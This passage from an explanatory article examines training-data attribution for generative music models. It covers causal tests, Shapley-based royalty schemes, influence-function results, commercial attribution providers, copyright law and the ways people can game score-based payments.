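Nine of eleven leading models credited only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Its balanced accuracy of 0.66 was the highest of any model, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

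Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models on their own answers, with the final statement in each answer corrected to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.85–0.90. When they instead trained one model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the model's statements to the user. The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of information. For instance, when a prompt contained two conflicting sources and the influential one was an answer from another AI, two of the fine-tuned models credited it less than 10% of the time.

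These models answered short factual questions, so four repeats could show whether the answer had changed. A long text would rarely come out the same twice, so a test would have to compare some feature of it instead. Removing one source at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out retraining. If two retrieved passages give the same answer, removing either one may not change the output, and both may go uncredited.

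### Choosing the sources in advance

In *Attribution-by-Design* (2025), Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose a music generator in which users choose the sources themselves. A user might pick one song from a catalogue for its guitar sound and another for its vocals. The system checks that the rights holders allow this use, gives the songs to the model as references and credits them. Morreale and colleagues argue that the connection between a track and its references is then certain rather than estimated.

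The system certainly supplied the songs, but they may have had little effect on the track, particularly if the model also trained on them or on similar music. The system could check a song's effect by generating the track again from the same noise without that song, but the proposal doesn't include this step. Credit based on a log of users' choices would be the same whether a song shaped the track or left it almost unchanged.

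The proposal also leaves out most of what the model learned in training. If a user chooses references only for the guitar and vocals, the melody may come from training data, although the system could pick another reference song for it. The encoders that convert reference songs into a form the model can use were also trained on other people's music. Morreale and colleagues regard influence from training as intractable for now and aim to make it as small as possible. Even so, a songwriter whose work is in the training set but not in the catalogue would never appear in a credit set.

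## Which causal question do payment schemes and copyright law ask?

A songwriter whose work appears in no credit set could still claim payment for training, or sue the developer. Neither claim necessarily depends on the work having changed a particular output. People use attribution for several purposes, and each one needs different information:

| Purpose | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|
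| Paying for use in training | Whether the work was in the training set |
| Dividing the revenue from one generated song | How likely that song would have been without each owner's works |
| Rewarding a work for everything it led to | What the model would produce if the work had never existed |
| Deciding whether an output copies a work | Whether the output's expression came from the work, by any route |
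| Measuring harm to a market | What authors would have earned without the model |

### Royalties from likelihoods

The royalty scheme proposed by Wang and colleagues is for the second purpose. It takes a finished output $x$ and measures how likely it would have been under models trained on the data of different groups of owners:

$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\varnothing(x)}.$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability under a model trained with the data of the owners in group $S$, and $p_\varnothing$ is the probability under a baseline model trained on none of their data. An owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the total, with any negative values set to zero.

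Suppose a song has a log-probability of −50 under the baseline model, −46 after adding A's catalogue, −49 after adding B's and −44 after adding both. The Shapley values are 4.5 for A and 1.5 for B. If a user pays a dollar for the song and the developer keeps nothing, A gets 75 cents and B gets 25.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the largest share went to the matching painter for pictures in the style of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso or Rembrandt, and to the matching brand for logos. For pictures of aquarium fish, the shares ranked four sources in the expected order: aquarium fish, other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture. That expectation is based on resemblance, so this is only a check that the results are plausible. But the shares need no separate test against retraining, because they come from models actually trained without each owner's data.

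To save computation, Wang and colleagues suggest calculating shares for a small fraction of transactions and scaling up the results, since owners need only a total payment. This reduces the number of outputs to evaluate but not the number of models to train.

### Generative Content ID

*Computational Copyright* proposes a scheme for much smaller units, single pieces of music. Its system, Generative Content ID, estimates how much leaving each piece out of training would change a generated song's log-probability, then multiplies that change by how much people play or license the song. A song's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its notes, so a piece's effect on any passage is the sum of its effects on the notes in that passage. If a video uses only ten seconds of the song, the royalties can reflect each piece's effect on those ten seconds.

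The researchers tested two fast methods on a model trained on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music and another fine-tuned on 28,000 excerpts of pop songs. They retrained the models without random subsets of the training data and compared the results with each method's predictions. The better method was LoGra, an influence function with compressed gradients. Its predictions had a rank correlation with the retraining results of 0.354 for the piano music and 0.410 for the pop songs. For three computer measures of musical similarity, the correlations on the pop songs were between 0.014 and 0.068.

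A test of LoGra has been used to conclude that causal attribution at scale is feasible. The test's correlations show that LoGra detects real influence, but they measure the combined effects of random groups of training pieces. A royalty payment depends on the effect of a single piece, which the test doesn't check.

The study also looked for "hidden influencers", training pieces that had high influence scores but did not sound like the output. A generated piece was less likely under a model retrained without them than under one retrained without the same number of random pieces. A scheme that paid by similarity would have missed these pieces. Human listeners would probably have missed them too, because their similarity ratings followed the computer measures.

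Influence scores still have to be turned into money. The researchers simulated payments for 500 generated songs under three rules, each paying only the highest-scoring training pieces for each song. The table shows how much of the money went to the best-paid 1% of training pieces:

| Rule | 1 piece paid per song | 10 pieces | 100 pieces | 500 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
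| In proportion to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| By rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

The influence scores are the same throughout, so they don't determine who gets paid. Splitting the payment equally among 500 pieces would give the 500th as much as the first, and the 501st nothing.

### Influence on one song or on every song

Some training pieces get high scores for almost every output. In their November 2026 study of music models, Han and colleagues point out that these pieces would receive part of every payment, whatever the model had generated. They therefore divide the score $z_{it}$ of training clip $i$ for output $t$ into three parts:

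$$z_{it}=z_i^{\text{global}}+z_{i,c(t)}^{\text{group}}+z_{it}^{\text{specific}}.$$

The global part is the clip's average score over all outputs. The group part is its average over a cluster of outputs, $c(t)$, minus the global part. The specific part is the rest of its score for a particular output in that cluster. If a clip averages 0.5 over all outputs and 0.8 over one cluster, and scores 1.5 for a song in that cluster, the parts are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7.

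Han and colleagues fine-tuned four music generators on 30,000 ten-second clips and applied nine versions of common attribution methods to 480 outputs. For each part of the score, they removed the 3,000 highest-scoring clips, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with removing 3,000 random clips. In every case, the outputs that should have been affected became less likely. The effects per token were small. In one model, removing the clips with the highest specific scores for a prompt lowered the log-probability of that prompt's outputs by about 0.007 per token more than that of similar outputs, but over a thousand tokens this would make an output about 1,400 times less likely.

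They use "functional dependency" to mean the way a model or its outputs depend on training data, as distinct from similarity. The clusters support this distinction because they hardly matched musical genres. Two outputs in the same cluster shared a genre only 9–20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

Han and colleagues suggest that global influence better supports a general payment for training than a payment tied to one song. This seems sensible, but subtracting global influence changes the causal question. The resulting specific score measures only whether a clip mattered more to this song than to others, even though a clip with a large global score may also have made this song more likely.

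A collecting society could pay for global influence from a general fund and for specific influence song by song, but the division between the two would depend on the attribution method. For one model, the global part made up 2% of the variation in scores with one method and 65% with another. The specific part also depends on how the outputs are grouped. Grouping by genre instead of by the model's own clusters changed between 20% and 57% of the top 50 clips for an output.

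### What commercial systems measure

STIM, a Swedish collecting society, separates payment for training from payment for outputs. Its AI licence divides the training money equally among all licensed works, which requires only a list of those works. For generated music, STIM plans to pay according to which works influenced the output, and it requires AI companies to use an attribution provider such as Sureel. STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method", and if it isn't reliable enough, STIM will pay according to how the company used the works in training.

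Warner Music bought Sureel in June 2026. According to ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026), Sureel's "AI DNA" system breaks a work into elements and records how AI models use them. Sureel said on an older version of its website that it observed each artist's influence during training and analysed each prompt. If so, its method may resemble the trajectory methods.

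Sureel also described a "decoupled" option for images. It encodes the training images with an AI model, then needs only the prompt and the generated picture to give each creator a percentage. The percentage could reflect how close the encodings are. Unless Sureel checked it against models trained without the creator's work, it is not evidence of what such models would have generated.

In Canada, the collecting society SOCAN chose Musical AI as an approved attribution partner in July 2026. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) describes a system that isolates each recording's influence on an output and produces a report for calculating royalties. SOCAN Magazine describes the results as percentages for the most influential songs. The percentages alone don't show whether the calculation involved a counterfactual.

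Some products sold as attribution tools appear to measure similarity. In *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking* (Pyo, 2026), Neutune said it could already identify source recordings and measure their contributions. Its Music DNA product does this by scanning generated tracks for source material. A scan can find a passage that matches an existing recording, but it can't show whether the model learned the passage from that recording. Attribution is easier for Neutune's remixing product, because a remix starts from a known recording.

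Sony's system reportedly works differently depending on whether the AI developer cooperates. Without cooperation, according to a report quoted by Complete Music Update (2026), it compares the generated music with existing music, which is also a similarity measure. The research behind the system is the unlearning method described in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025). According to Complete Music Update, there is a fairly big gap between that paper and the claims in the press.

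None of these providers appears to have published a test of a commercial music product against retrained models. Sony AI's retraining tests of MUCS, a related method, were on images. Other companies don't try to measure influence. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide money based on how much each owner contributed to the dataset, which anyone with the dataset can check.

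### Copying, access and independent creation

In US law, an output influenced by a work infringes it only if the output copies protected expression from the work and is substantially similar to it. Independent creation is a defence, however close the match. Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of copying, so courts usually infer it from similarity together with access, meaning an opportunity to see or hear the earlier work. Copying doesn't have to be deliberate. In 1976, a US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' song "He's So Fine".

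In copyright law, access means an opportunity to copy, though *Computational Copyright* describes it as influence on the output. A work's presence in the training set is good evidence of access, but whether the output's expression came from that work is a further causal question.

Suppose that a model generates a close copy of an artist's poster, and that retraining without the artist's file makes no difference. This zero leave-one-out effect doesn't settle any of the legal questions by itself:

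- **Access:** the developer had the file, whatever a retrained model would do.
- **Substantial similarity:** this is a comparison of the two pictures, so retraining has no bearing on it.
- **Copying:** the model may have learned the poster from this file or from another scan. In both cases, the expression came from the artist.
- **Independent creation:** the retrained model may still have trained on other scans or adaptations. A fairer test would remove everything that stems from the poster, as in Cohen's clean room. Even if that model generated the poster, it would show only that independent creation was possible, not that it happened here.

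A large effect doesn't prove infringement either. A work can make an output more likely by teaching the model facts or a style, which copyright doesn't protect.

Some claims don't concern outputs. *Computational Copyright* mentions the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which was about the use of pirated books for training. The plaintiffs' case didn't depend on showing that any book had changed an output.

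Another question is whether the model itself contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that more than a hundred pending lawsuits allege infringement by generative AI. They expect courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. That test depends on how the existing model responds to prompts. A duplicate in the training data could reduce a file's leave-one-out effect to zero while leaving the work just as easy to extract.

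Authors suing OpenAI have also argued that AI-generated works harm them by "market dilution", meaning that large numbers of new works compete with theirs even if none copies them. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) describes a brief by the Authors Alliance that opposes this theory as contrary to copyright principles. The relevant counterfactual for the theory is a market without the model's output, and removing one book at a time from the training data would reveal almost nothing about such a market.

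### What attribution decay implies for courts

Gifford told MIT that generative models are creative and don't simply copy their training data. He argues that if an output is unrelated to any individual training example, this raises questions about fair use, whether the output can be copyrighted, and how to pay authors. Dai told Semafor, "We might have to rethink what intellectual property means".

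Attribution decay seems to have less effect on infringement than this suggests. If an output isn't substantially similar to any existing work, it doesn't infringe, whether or not anyone can attribute it. If it is similar to one, a tiny effect from each file doesn't rule out copying, as the poster shows. Decay is a bigger problem for royalty schemes that pay each owner for their work's effect on a particular output, because most of those effects may be close to zero.

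James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution would be valuable if it could show whether a similarity was due to copying or coincidence. He thinks Dai and Gifford's work suggests that attribution will fail for interesting models, so courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying. His conclusion is reasonable for removing one source at a time, but Cohen's clean room might still distinguish copying from coincidence if a court could establish which works to remove and have someone retrain the model.

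### When people are paid by score

Once scores determine payments, people have a reason to change their data to raise their scores. Under a leave-one-out rule, someone can reduce a rival's payment to nearly zero by uploading a duplicate of the rival's song, although the duplicate earns nothing either. If each work in a licence gets an equal share, an owner may gain by splitting one long work into several short ones.

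The Shapley value rewards extra copies when each file is a unit, as in the pirated poster example. Treating each person as a unit prevents this only if nobody can register under several names. Splitting a work can also increase its owner's share of the credit when works complement each other. Suppose an output needs one file from each of two owners, so each gets half the credit. If one owner divides their file into two that are both needed and registers them separately, their share rises to two thirds.

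Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler kind of manipulation in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*. They studied distributed training, in which participants train a shared model without exchanging their data. In their main tests, ten participants trained an image classifier, and a server scored each one's contribution with a form of the Shapley value. The lowest-scoring participant then added a small amount of artificial data designed to raise its score.

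In all nine combinations of dataset and model, that participant rose from last place to between second and seventh. In one case, its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, while the classifier's accuracy hardly changed (76.8% before and 77.6% after). Across all nine, the change in accuracy ranged from −4.4 to +7.1 percentage points. A standard filter for suspicious contributions detected the manipulation in at most 2% of rounds. Leave-one-out scores were also vulnerable to manipulation.

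The models tested were classifiers, so the size of the gains may not carry over to royalties for generated music. The scores may still have been right about the data's effect, since the artificial examples filled gaps in the participant's real data. A payment scheme can rely on correct measurements and still pay people for producing data to suit the measurement. Checking identities and merging duplicates would make the simpler tricks harder but wouldn't stop this one, because the added data need not copy anyone else's.
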